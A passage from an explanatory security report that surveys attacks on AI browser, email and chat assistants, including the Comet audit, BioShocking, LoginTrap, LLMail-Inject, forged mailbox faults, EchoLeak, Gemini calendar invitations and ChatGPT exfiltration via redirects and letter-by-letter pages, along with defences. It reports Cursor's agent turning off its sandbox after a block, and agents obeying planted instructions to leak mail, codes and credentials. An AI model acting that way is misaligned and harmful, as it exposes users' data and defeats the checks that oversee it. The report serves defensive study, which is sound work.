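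The first result goes beyond Roesner and Kohlbrenner's conclusion. Even a model that resisted every injection would have leaked the data, because copying it was a reasonable reading of the user's request. The user might not have known that part of the page came from another site. Many private pages cannot be embedded this way, which limits the risk.

To restore the policy, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, an addition to BrowserOS that labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent summarises or combines information, the result inherits the labels of its sources. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to approve any mismatch. In the main tests it reduced violations to zero and made tasks 2 to 6% slower.

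SOPGuard relies on the model to work out which sources contributed to a piece of text, so an attacker could try to corrupt that judgement with an injection. The researchers tried this themselves, with little success. The approval step may be a bigger weakness, since most testers in the Anthropic study approved a plainly dangerous command.

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule that requires no judgement by the model. If a conversation contains material from one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains material from two or more, the agent may send none. This would stop another site from stealing mail, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then placing an order. Google's less restrictive approach in Chrome limits the agent to sites related to its task.

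### Comet before and after its launch

In April 2025, Trail of Bits auditors stole Gmail messages through Comet. They started from a map of two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and looked for tools that moved data between them, such as those for fetching a page, controlling the browser and searching its history.

They used four techniques, alone or in combination. The attacker's page presented its instructions as:

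- guidance on how to summarise the page;
- a security check that the agent had to pass;
- a message from the system;
- a message from the user.

In one of the five exploits, the user asked the agent to summarize the attacker's page. Instructions on the page sent the agent to another address on the same site as part of a supposed check. That address redirected the browser to Gmail, where the user was logged in. The agent copied what it found there and submitted it to the attacker, as though completing the check.

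Because of the redirect, the agent did not have to decide to open the user's mail. A script in an ordinary browser could also send the user to Gmail, but the same-origin policy would stop it from reading the messages. Comet's agent could read them and pass them on.

The most elaborate exploit used two pages. The first contained a forged user message giving the agent permission to share personal information with the attacker's site, and the second relied on that permission. Trivial details could also determine whether an attack worked. For example, the agent recognised one payload as fraudulent after the auditors made a small correction to its wording. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

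Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. But in August 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib described another indirect injection against Comet on the blog of Brave, a rival browser company. Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* describes what appears to be the same case. Text behind a Reddit spoiler tag, which hides words until a reader clicks, made a browser agent give away two-factor authentication codes. Sites use these codes to stop someone who has only a password from logging in. The attacker could post the text in a comment and didn't need their own website.

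### BioShocking

In June 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack that worked on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The company called it BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character acts on a false picture of reality.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on the attacker's page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple questions, so the agent learns that the usual rules do not apply. In the last step, the agent has to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to the user's work account on GitHub, where the text box contains login credentials. All six agents tested copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker as part of the puzzle.

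LayerX used a harmless test file and does not report how many attempts it made, so the result shows that the attack was possible on each product but not how often it would work. LayerX attributes the failure to the fictional setting, which is plausible, but it reports no comparison with the same request outside a game. The redirect may explain part of the result, because it hid the destination from the agent in much the same way as in the Comet audit.

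The user's request makes the attack harder to classify. Someone who asks an agent to win a game has also asked it to follow the game's instructions, so by Chang and colleagues' reasoning, most of the page's instructions were legitimate. The attack began when a step in the game required data from an account unrelated to the game. A browser could detect that change of site without judging whether the page's text was malicious.

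LayerX reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX's account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies did not reply. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX found that the patch failed.

### Deceptive pages and ordinary browser flaws

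Some researchers think prompt injection is too narrow a way to describe attacks on browser agents. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, a paper from May 2026, argues that existing threat models overlook tricks that criminals designed for people. It lists 20 attacks that use either traditional web techniques or weaknesses in language models, and its researchers built 18 of them. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more powerful form. The researchers tried 14 of the attacks on four major models and reproduced them.

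The paper explains this by treating the agent as a confused deputy that cannot tell the steps of its task from a traditional web attack. A person who wants to read an article may close a fake warning because it has nothing to do with the article, while an agent may treat the warning as another obstacle to clear before it can finish. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* takes its name from one such trick, ClickFix, in which a false error message persuades a person to paste in a harmful command.

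*WAAA!* exaggerates when it describes earlier research as concerned only with injection. *When Bots Take the Bait* had already studied social engineering against web agents in January 2026. Other researchers had tested "dark patterns", page designs that push visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites a test in which manipulative designs deceived agents 70% of the time, compared with 31% for people. In another test it cites, a single dark pattern diverted agents from their tasks 41% of the time. Stronger agents were more susceptible, so more capable models may not solve the problem on their own. An earlier survey had found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites, so agents can encounter them even when no criminal is involved.

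*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that simple attacker-owned websites could obtain private data from agents without injections, hidden text or dark patterns. The researchers tested 12 recent models with three kinds of agent software. Their system could generate thousands of such sites in hours.

Ordinary browser flaws can also expose the user, as Weizman and his colleagues at Forever Security found when they examined the browsers inside five AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) explains that the makers had relaxed normal browser rules so that the AI could preview projects or read open pages. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a file in a malicious project could let that file read the rest of the disk.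 The AI offered the link, but a browser flaw let the file read the disk. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of October 29, 2026.

The flaw in Cursor, another of the tools, did involve the model. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked the user to approve running it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time. Cursor released a fix on October 1.

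### A false request to log in

*LoginTrap*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that falls between injection and traditional phishing. The attacker copies a genuine web page and adds a pop-up that makes logging in appear necessary. The pop-up leads to a login page that the attacker also controls. The attacker does not know the user's task, which model the agent uses or how the agent works, and cannot see its reasoning.

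The attack proceeds in four stages:

1. A language model summarises the copied page and suggests what visitors might want to do there.
2. It writes several reasons to log in that would suit the page.
3. Two test models each predict what an agent would do, one of them after a warning about suspicious instructions. If both choose to log in, the attacker uses that text, and otherwise the system revises it.
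4. The agent visits the page during an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if it clicks through and enters private information in the login form.

One study used copies of 80 pages and 1,175 tasks from an existing collection to test the agent software Browser-Use with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents opened a false login page in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%. The attack succeeded on each of the 80 pages at least once within nine attempts. With GPT-4o in three agent programs, the average success rate was 79%.

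Once they had opened the form, Gemini and Claude were the most likely to complete it, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often stopped partway or returned to the original task. The researchers suggest that an agent that is better at completing tasks may also be better at completing the attacker's login process. None of the four models is among the most capable available at the end of 2026, so the rates may not apply to current products.

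The test also starts with the agent already on a copied page instead of the real one, which is difficult for an attacker to arrange. Search results, adverts or links could lead the agent there, but the success rate does not include the chance that they fail.

### Which of these attacks are injections

The table applies the narrow definition of prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions displace the user's, to the attacks on browser agents.

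| Attack | Is it prompt injection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mail theft in the Comet audit | Yes | The page's instructions replaced the request for a summary |
| BioShocking | Yes, at the last step | The user asked for a game, not for the use of a work account |
| LoginTrap | Borderline | The page gave a false reason to log in as part of the user's own task |
| A plain form that requests private data | No | The agent misjudged what to share |
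| A private iframe copied into a summary | No | The agent followed the user's request too broadly |
| Files read through a coding tool's browser | No | The browser failed to restrict a local file |

*LoginTrap* describes its attack as a "phishing-style" indirect prompt injection. One argument against calling it prompt injection is that the agent still pursues the user's goal, such as finding a flight or comparing products, but is misled about what that requires. A person might believe the same notice, and Piet and colleagues would exclude from prompt injection any content that deceives people and models equally.

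Nobody tested the LoginTrap pages on people, so it is unknown whether they deceive people and language models equally. The attacker chose the wording because language models responded to it, which suggests that it may exploit models in particular. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's broader definition would include LoginTrap either way, because a false claim makes an improper action look proper.

Whether an attack is classed as prompt injection or deceptive design affects which defences and test results are relevant. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages could help against the Comet exploits, but a false notice need not contain an obvious instruction, and a plain form contains no malicious text to detect. A low success rate for injections would therefore not show that an agent is safe from deceptive pages. *Harness Matters* (2026), which compares the security of web agents, treats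 prompt injection and deceptive design as separate attacks. A browser agent's threat model should cover both and keep them separate.

Checking a website's identity can help protect private information from copied sites. In the LoginTrap tests, the user had already given the agent the private information as background. If the information had instead been a password stored in a manager that offers each password only on the correct domain, the manager would not have offered it on the copied site. The same check would not protect a home address or card number that the user had included in the request.

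## Email agents

Because a mailbox accepts messages from strangers, an attacker can get hostile text to an email agent just by sending it. A browser agent, by comparison, reads a hostile page only if something leads it there. The table gives the threat model for an agent that can search, read, draft, send and delete mail.

| Question | Answer for an email agent |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone who has the victim's address, including people the victim knows |
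| What access do they have? | The text of a message, invitation or shared document, but no login to the account and no control of the agent |
| What do they know? | The address, sometimes the product, rarely what the user will ask |
| What do they want? | Private mail, messages in the victim's name, a false answer, or a damaged mailbox |
| Which assets are in reach? | The mailbox, the accounts that depend on it, and anything else the agent can operate |
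| Whom does the system trust? | The user, the mail provider and the software that runs the agent |
| What must the victim do? | Use the agent on their mail as usual |

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) assumes an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and controls only the emails they send. The agent's permissions limit the harm. If the user has let the agent search mail but not delete it, an attacker who takes over the agent has the same limits.

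To reach the model, the message must get past the spam filter, which is easier for plain text than for a malicious attachment, and the agent must load it while working. If the user asks for the latest mail, the agent will load a newly arrived message. If the user asks about a particular project, a search determines which messages the model sees, so the attacker has to guess the subject. If the assistant processes each message on arrival, the attacker doesn't need to depend on what the user asks for. Gavish notes that an injection may take effect without any direct input from the user.

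### Why a mailbox is a master key

Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through their registered email address. Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, call this a single point of failure, because someone who gets into the mailbox can also get into the accounts that rely on it. Sites also send one-time login codes by email, and some let a person with access to the mailbox turn off multi-factor authentication.

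An attacker who controls an email agent can reset the passwords of the user's other accounts without logging in to the mailbox, by having the agent forward the reset messages. The agent must forward each message before its reset link expires, so the attack works better against an agent that handles mail automatically than against one that waits for the user's questions.

A hijacked agent can also search the mailbox for the victim's most frequent correspondents, who are likely to trust the victim, and email them from the victim's real address. A recipient who checks the sender before opening a link would find the correct address.

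### Microsoft's injection contest

Microsoft and its partners ran a public contest to test how hard it is to make an email assistant act on a stranger's message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions between December 2024 and April 2025. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant, whose user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of recent mail. To win, the participant had to make the assistant call its email-sending tool with a specified recipient and text.

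The contest had four levels. On two of them, the attacker's email was always among the two or ten messages in the assistant's context. On the other two, it had to rank among the ten most relevant results of a search. On the hardest level, the attacker also had to get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

Participants knew which defence they faced:

- a classifier that looked for injections in the text;
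- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the mail;
- a second language model acting as a judge;
- spotlighting, which marks outside text and instructs the model not to obey it;
- all of these together.

In the first phase, the organisers recorded what the assistant would have done even when a defence detected the email. The figures are rounded.

| Emails that reached the assistant | Number | Called the sending tool | Called it with the right recipient and text |
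|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 180,000 | 7,200 | 3,000 |
| Detected | 183,000 | 34,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions completed every step. Detected emails triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected ones. The emails that work best on the assistant also tend to be easier to detect, so an attacker faces a trade-off.

A persistent attacker has much better odds than 1%. On the data-theft level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across the levels, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. An attacker can practise on their own account first to avoid sending a real victim hundreds of strange emails, which would attract attention. The contest helped participants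 by reporting which steps of each attempt had worked.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences on. Because the organisers had changed several things at once, it is unclear which change mattered most. They also left out the two levels that involved a search.

The text classifier misses many attacks because ordinary emails often contain instructions too, and some winning entries looked like a hurried note from a colleague. Two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, while the judge caught 99.4%.

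Both contest models are now old, so Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on newer ones. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The researchers then had a model write 500 new emails based on techniques from the contest. Without further refinement, these worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

### How a forged fault misleads the agent

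An email that openly orders an agent to send out private mail conflicts with what the user asked for. Wu and colleagues describe the agent's decision in notation that shows where this conflict arises. In slightly simplified form, the agent's decision context at step *t* is

*C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩

where *P* is the system prompt, *I* is the user's instruction, *M*ₜ is the mailbox content available so far and Ω is the set of mailbox tools. From this context the agent infers the mailbox's operational state, such as whether it is working normally:

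*E*ₜ = Φ(*C*ₜ)

It then chooses an action:

*a*ₜ = π(*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, Ω)

The action is either an email operation or ⊥, which stands for a refusal or a safe text reply. The functions Φ and π both describe the behaviour of a single language model.

The attacker can write only part of *M*ₜ. Older attacks put an instruction there, which has to compete with *P* and *I*. Wu and colleagues' attacker instead tries to change *E*ₜ by writing a false sign that the mailbox has a technical fault and explaining why some action would repair it. If the agent believes the fault is real, the harmful action looks like a repair it must complete before it can finish the user's task. The agent still appears to be working for its user, so there is no open conflict to make it refuse.

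The trick suits email because genuine delivery failures and storage warnings also arrive as messages. The agents in the study did not routinely check whether such messages were true. They inferred the state of the mailbox from text, some of which a stranger could supply.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the attack. The full attack succeeded in 73.54% of trials, compared with 23.13% without the false fault and 40.42% without the explanation of the repair. Two reviewers also read the model's written reasoning in all 353 successful trials and found that it treated the fault as real every time. This is weaker evidence, because the payload supplied that reasoning and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action.

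### Five operations and four harms

An attacker who has taken over the agent can use up to five operations: showing content to the user, searching, creating a draft, sending a draft and deleting a message. Wu and colleagues combined them to produce four harms.

| Harm | Operations used | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of private mail | Search, draft, send | A planted billing email reached the attacker's account | 76.67% |
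| Phishing the victim's contacts | Search, draft, send | A test contact received the attacker's link from the victim's account | 67.50% |
| Deceptive answer | Show content | The agent's reply matched the attacker's text | 79.17% |
| Mailbox pollution | Draft or delete | At least ten new drafts appeared, or chosen messages disappeared | 70.83% |

The theft test did not include password-reset links, but it used the same operations that stealing them would require, so an agent that sends a billing email to an attacker could probably send a reset email too.

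The 480 trials covered these four harms on six models. Each pairing of harm and model had five payloads, and each payload ran in four agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). The success rate ranged from 57.50% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.00% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the frameworks shared payloads, the trials are not fully independent, and the overall rate is less precise than it would be with 480 independent trials.

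Four older methods based on fixed templates succeeded in only 4.58 to 8.13% of trials, but they are weak competitors. When Wu and colleagues had a language model write attacks in the style of a mail administrator, without the structured false fault, the attacks succeeded 22.50% of the time. TAP, an automated method that repeatedly revises its attacks, reached 33.13%. TAP used Vicuna-13B, an old and fairly small model, to write its payloads, while the new attack used the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This may account for part of the 40-percentage-point gap between TAP and the new attack.

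Both this study and the contest follow-up tested GPT-5.2. The false faults worked on it 72.50% of the time, compared with 2% for the emails based on contest techniques. The two tests used different software and goals, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only with the contest-based emails would have considered it nearly immune.

### All 63 applications

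Wu and colleagues also attacked 63 email applications, most of which had public release histories. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and kept those that could complete a task with a test mailbox. The sample therefore represents projects published on those sites better than it represents the assistants built into Gmail or Outlook.

The attack stole data from all 63 applications with each of the six models. It also worked through all ten email services tested, on every application compatible with them. But the researchers kept sending payloads until one succeeded. In the Gmail tests, they needed 696 attempts to get 378 successes, a success rate of about 54% per attempt. The attack took an average of 1.41 attempts to succeed against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.40 against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

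Fifty-seven of the 63 applications were fully automated and could send or delete mail without asking the user each time. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations. Wu and colleagues report stealing data from these six too, but do not say whether a tester approved the sending. The result is therefore stronger evidence about automated agents than about those that ask first.

The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it, including the makers of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The paper does not list the identifiers because the flaws were still unfixed when it came out.

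### Checking whether the fault is real

The most effective defence in the study does not try to recognise malicious text. EmailStateGuard, a prototype by Wu and colleagues, makes two checks before the agent acts on a supposed fault:

1. It queries the mail server through the user's authenticated connection, for example to find out how much storage is in use. If the server's records contradict the email, it blocks the action.
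2. If the fault is real, it checks whether the tool, the recipient and the scope of the action fit the user's task. A full mailbox does not justify sending private mail to an unknown address.

With this guard in place, none of the 480 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 71 to 73% with general warnings in the prompt, 60.63% with a specific warning about mailbox faults, and about 70% with detectors that inspected the text. Progent, which restricts the agent's tools according to the user's task, reduced the rate to 26.67%.

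The zero shows that the guard stops the attack it was built for. Nobody revised the payloads to get around it, and the paper does not report how often the guard would block legitimate work. The server can also confirm only some claims. It records how full the mailbox is, but not whether a manager approved a payment, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chats. In early 2025, an outsider could use it to steal data even though it could not send email by itself. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

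Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the threat model. The attacker is outside the organisation and cannot query Copilot, but can send an email to an employee who occasionally uses it. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker's email arrives, with instructions that look like ordinary business text.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
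3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains private data.
4. The employee's browser automatically requests the image, which delivers the data to the attacker.

Four controls failed along the way, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains.

| Control | Its purpose | Why it failed |
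|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious text away from the model | The email read like a request to an employee |
| Link removal | Remove outside links and images from answers | The filter missed a less common format |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch pages from other domains |
| Source references | Show the user which messages an answer drew on | Copilot followed an instruction to leave the email out |

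The theft depended on the first three failures, and the missing reference helped to hide it. If the content security policy had been the only control that worked, the attacker could still have put a link in the answer and waited for the employee to click it. Link removal and the content security policy are conventional software controls, and their gaps were ordinary engineering mistakes. A designer can fix these without making the model better at recognising an injection.

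The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved. This data could be very sensitive, but the attacker did not have free access to the whole mailbox, because the employee's question largely determined what Copilot retrieved. The researchers covered many common workplace subjects in one long email to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. Ravia reports that this worked for various questions, but gives no success rate.

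Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The browser sent the data out when it displayed an answer, which provided the external communication that the lethal trifecta requires. A designer who removes an agent's ability to send messages therefore also has to check what will load when the user views the agent's answers.

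### Attacks by calendar invitation

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini does not display images from external addresses, so EchoLeak's route would not work there. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant by other routes. They mostly put a payload in the title of a calendar invitation, but also used email subjects and shared documents.

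Gemini divides its work among specialised agents for services such as the calendar and smart-home devices, and a main model coordinates them. The calendar agent cannot call the home agent directly, but the main model can. When the user asks about upcoming events, the calendar agent passes their titles to the main model, so a payload in a title gets past the separation between agents as part of an ordinary answer.

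In many of the attacks, the harmful action happened only after the user sent another message, such as "thanks". By then, the user had seen a normal list of events and had no reason to connect it with what followed. With this method, the researchers opened a window, turned on a boiler and started a Zoom video stream of the user. They also made an Android phone open a web address containing the titles of six meetings, which sent the titles to an outside server.

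The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask about their events, which many people do every day. It is zero-click under this report's definition.

The invitation must first appear in the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The stricter settings make the attack harder for strangers, but the known-senders setting does not stop a former partner or an employer who has written to the victim before. These people may have the strongest motive to locate the victim.

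Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and rate 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Each rating combines the damage an attack could do with its likelihood, which is scored on factors such as equipment, expertise, preparation time and what the victim must do. The likelihood score therefore measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often Gemini follows the payload, and the paper reports no success rates. For two scenarios, lasting disinformation and a self-spreading email, the researchers relied on earlier work or on reasoning from their other results.

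The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, improving its detection of suspicious links and adding classifiers for malicious instructions. It says the defences held when it then reran the original attacks and many variations. The researchers estimate that a set of defences they propose would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much skill and equipment an attacker would then need, and did not test it.

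### What user confirmation stops

Confirmation works best against actions that the user did not ask for and would notice. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for approval before deleting them. The same check would give the user a chance to stop Gemini from opening a window on instructions hidden in an invitation. In Wu and colleagues' controlled trials, 12 of the 127 failed attacks ended because the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation.

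When the software asks a user to approve an email, it should show the actual address and text from the tool call. If an attacker has changed the recipient of a reply, a prompt that reads only "Send this reply?" would hide the change. A description of the email written by the model is less reliable, because the attacker may have influenced it.

Users may approve a harmful action even when the agent's request describes it accurately, as most testers did in the Anthropic study. A forged fault could make them even less likely to refuse. If the agent repeats a forged warning that the mailbox is full and asks to delete old messages, the request may seem sensible. The same false claim would then deceive both the agent and the user, and showing the user the exact list of messages would not expose it.

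Requiring confirmation also makes an agent less useful. A company that uses one to answer customers overnight cannot have an employee approve every reply. Nassi and colleagues also suggest telling users what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it. That would help someone whose window an attack had opened, but a user cannot reliably take back a private email once the attacker has received it.

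User confirmation does not stop a deceptive summary, because the agent takes no action that needs approval. The user asks for the latest email, and the agent answers with text the attacker chose, such as a false bill. This harm succeeded most often of the four that Wu and colleagues tested, and they note that it remains possible in the applications that require confirmation. Asking the user before sending each email would not have stopped EchoLeak either, because Copilot only displayed an answer.

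Such a summary can be more persuasive than the email behind it. A person who opens a message can see the sender's address and any warning from the mail provider, but a summary may leave both out. Nassi and colleagues add that people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than the same link in an email or text message.

Gemini removes suspicious links from its summaries and can notify the user when it has blocked malicious content. Removing links would not stop the user from copying a false phone number or bank account number from the summary. Showing the original message and its sender beside the summary would let the user check it, if ordinary software retrieves both and the model cannot alter them.

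## Chatbots

A chatbot with no tools, no memory and no way to look anything up gives an outsider little to attack. The attacker has to get the user to paste in the payload, perhaps by posting it on a forum and claiming that it improves answers. The payload can then distort the chatbot's answers, but the attacker never sees the conversation, and the effect ends when the user starts a new one.

Few popular chatbots are this simple. ChatGPT can browse the web, read files and connect to services such as Gmail, and its memory is on by default, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Each of these features gives an attacker new options.

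| Feature | New access for the attacker | New asset at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Any page, or comment on a page, that the chatbot reads | The truth of its answers on that subject |
| File upload | Any document the user shares | The contents of the user's files |
| Links and images in answers | None | The conversation, which can leave inside a web address |
| Memory | A payload from one session can act in later ones | Stored facts about the user, and future answers |
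| Connected accounts | Anyone who can email the user or share a document with them | Mail, files and code, and sometimes the power to change them |

These features are more dangerous in combination. If a chatbot can only search the web, an attacker can corrupt its answers. If it can also display images, the attacker can learn what the user has said, because an image's address can carry words from the conversation, as in EchoLeak.

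A link normally leaks data only when someone clicks it, but PromptArmor, a security company, points out that messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of each link in a message. If an assistant replies through one of these apps, the data can leak as soon as the reply appears.

### Seven flaws in ChatGPT

In November 2025 the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which describes seven weaknesses and attack techniques affecting ChatGPT. According to the report, ChatGPT uses another model, SearchGPT, to open web pages. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so in theory an attacker who takes it over finds nothing to steal.

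| Finding | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Control of SearchGPT when the user asked for a summary of the page |
| Search results | Control of SearchGPT when the user only asked a question |
| Pre-filled links | A prompt that ChatGPT ran as soon as the user clicked |
| Links on an approved domain | A way past the check on links and images |
| Conversation injection | Control of ChatGPT itself, by way of SearchGPT's answer |
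| Hidden text | A display bug that kept part of an answer out of the user's sight |
| Memory injection | A lasting instruction among the user's stored memories |

Conversation injection bypassed the separation between the two models, which kept private data away from SearchGPT but still let ChatGPT read SearchGPT's output. The attacker's page made SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, which became part of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the whole conversation and followed the instructions. Gemini's calendar agent had the same weakness because it passed the title of a malicious invitation to the main model.

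For the attack through search results, the researchers built websites on obscure subjects, including one about a team called LLM Ninjas. They showed the payload only to OpenAI's software. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it found the site and gave the answer they had planted. The attack was zero-click because the user did not have to name or open a page. It was an easy case because no other site was competing to answer the question.

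To get data out, the researchers had to get past a check that ChatGPT ran on web addresses before displaying them. The check always approved addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed sites, so every site in Bing's index could be reached through an approved address. The researchers could not add data to these addresses, so they had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then spelled out the private data by loading the pages for its letters in order.

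Tenable combined the findings into four complete attacks:

- a summary of a blog post ended with a link to a malicious site;
- a comment on a blog post made ChatGPT leak private information when the user sent a follow-up message;
- an ordinary question produced an answer that the attacker controlled;
- a planted memory made ChatGPT leak information with every later response.

Tenable showed the first three working on ChatGPT 5 and the memory attack on the older ChatGPT 4o. It gave no success rates.

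### What OpenAI fixed

The record is clearest for pre-filled links. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) gives a timeline that begins with Tenable's report on April 15, 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out a fix on April 30, but Tenable found a week later that the problem remained. On July 11, OpenAI said it had improved its link check and added protection against automatic submission, using information from the browser about which site had sent the visitor.

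Two other Tenable advisories from early 2025 listed no fix at release. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) covers the approved Bing addresses, and *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025) covers planted memories. By November, Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven problems, but it did not specify which, and several of its demonstrations still worked.

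OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter rule for links. It explains that a list of trusted domains is not enough, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. ChatGPT now automatically loads an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, because it existed before the conversation. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for an alternative or warns the user.

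The rule blocks addresses that contain private data, but an agent can still leak information through its choice of public addresses. An attacker could publish a page for each letter and wait for the crawler to find them all. Radware and Ayush Paul both used letter-by-letter methods, against ChatGPT and Claude respectively, to get around bans on addresses that the model had composed itself. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make spelling out data harder but would still let a little through. The article also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of new features.

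### The address behind a "Summarize with AI" button

Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. Opening the address loads the assistant's site with the prompt already in the text box, and some sites have also submitted it automatically. A blog can use this to offer a button that opens a chatbot with a request to summarise the current article.

Whoever makes the button can add a second request. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were using such buttons to ask assistants to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them first. Its researchers called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, they examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

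All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. The companies needed little skill because a free software package supplies the code for the buttons. Its promoters market it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The instruction reaches the model as the user's own message, like the forged commands in the BragJack attack. It is still a prompt injection, because the user asked only for a summary and someone else wrote the rest of the message. The simplest remedy is for the assistant's site to wait for the user to press send before submitting the prompt, though a user who expects a summary may not read the prompt first.

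Microsoft's study counts attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration, an assistant listed a fictional website as a trusted source in its memory. But Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The count could also greatly understate how common the buttons are, because it covers only web addresses that appeared in email.

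### Whether planted promotion works

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and that an injection can backfire. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. One document, about a little-known brand, contained a promotional payload. With the payload, GPT-4o mini ranked the product in its top two in 40% of runs, up from 17% without it. The share fell from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

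When Paeng also added persuasive text to the document, Opus never ranked the product in its top two in 50 runs, even though the other three documents about the brand were unaltered. When Paeng removed the altered document, Opus ranked the product in its top two in 28% of runs, so the brand did worse with the injection than without the document. Paeng suggests that a company could exploit this by planting a clumsy promotion of its rival.

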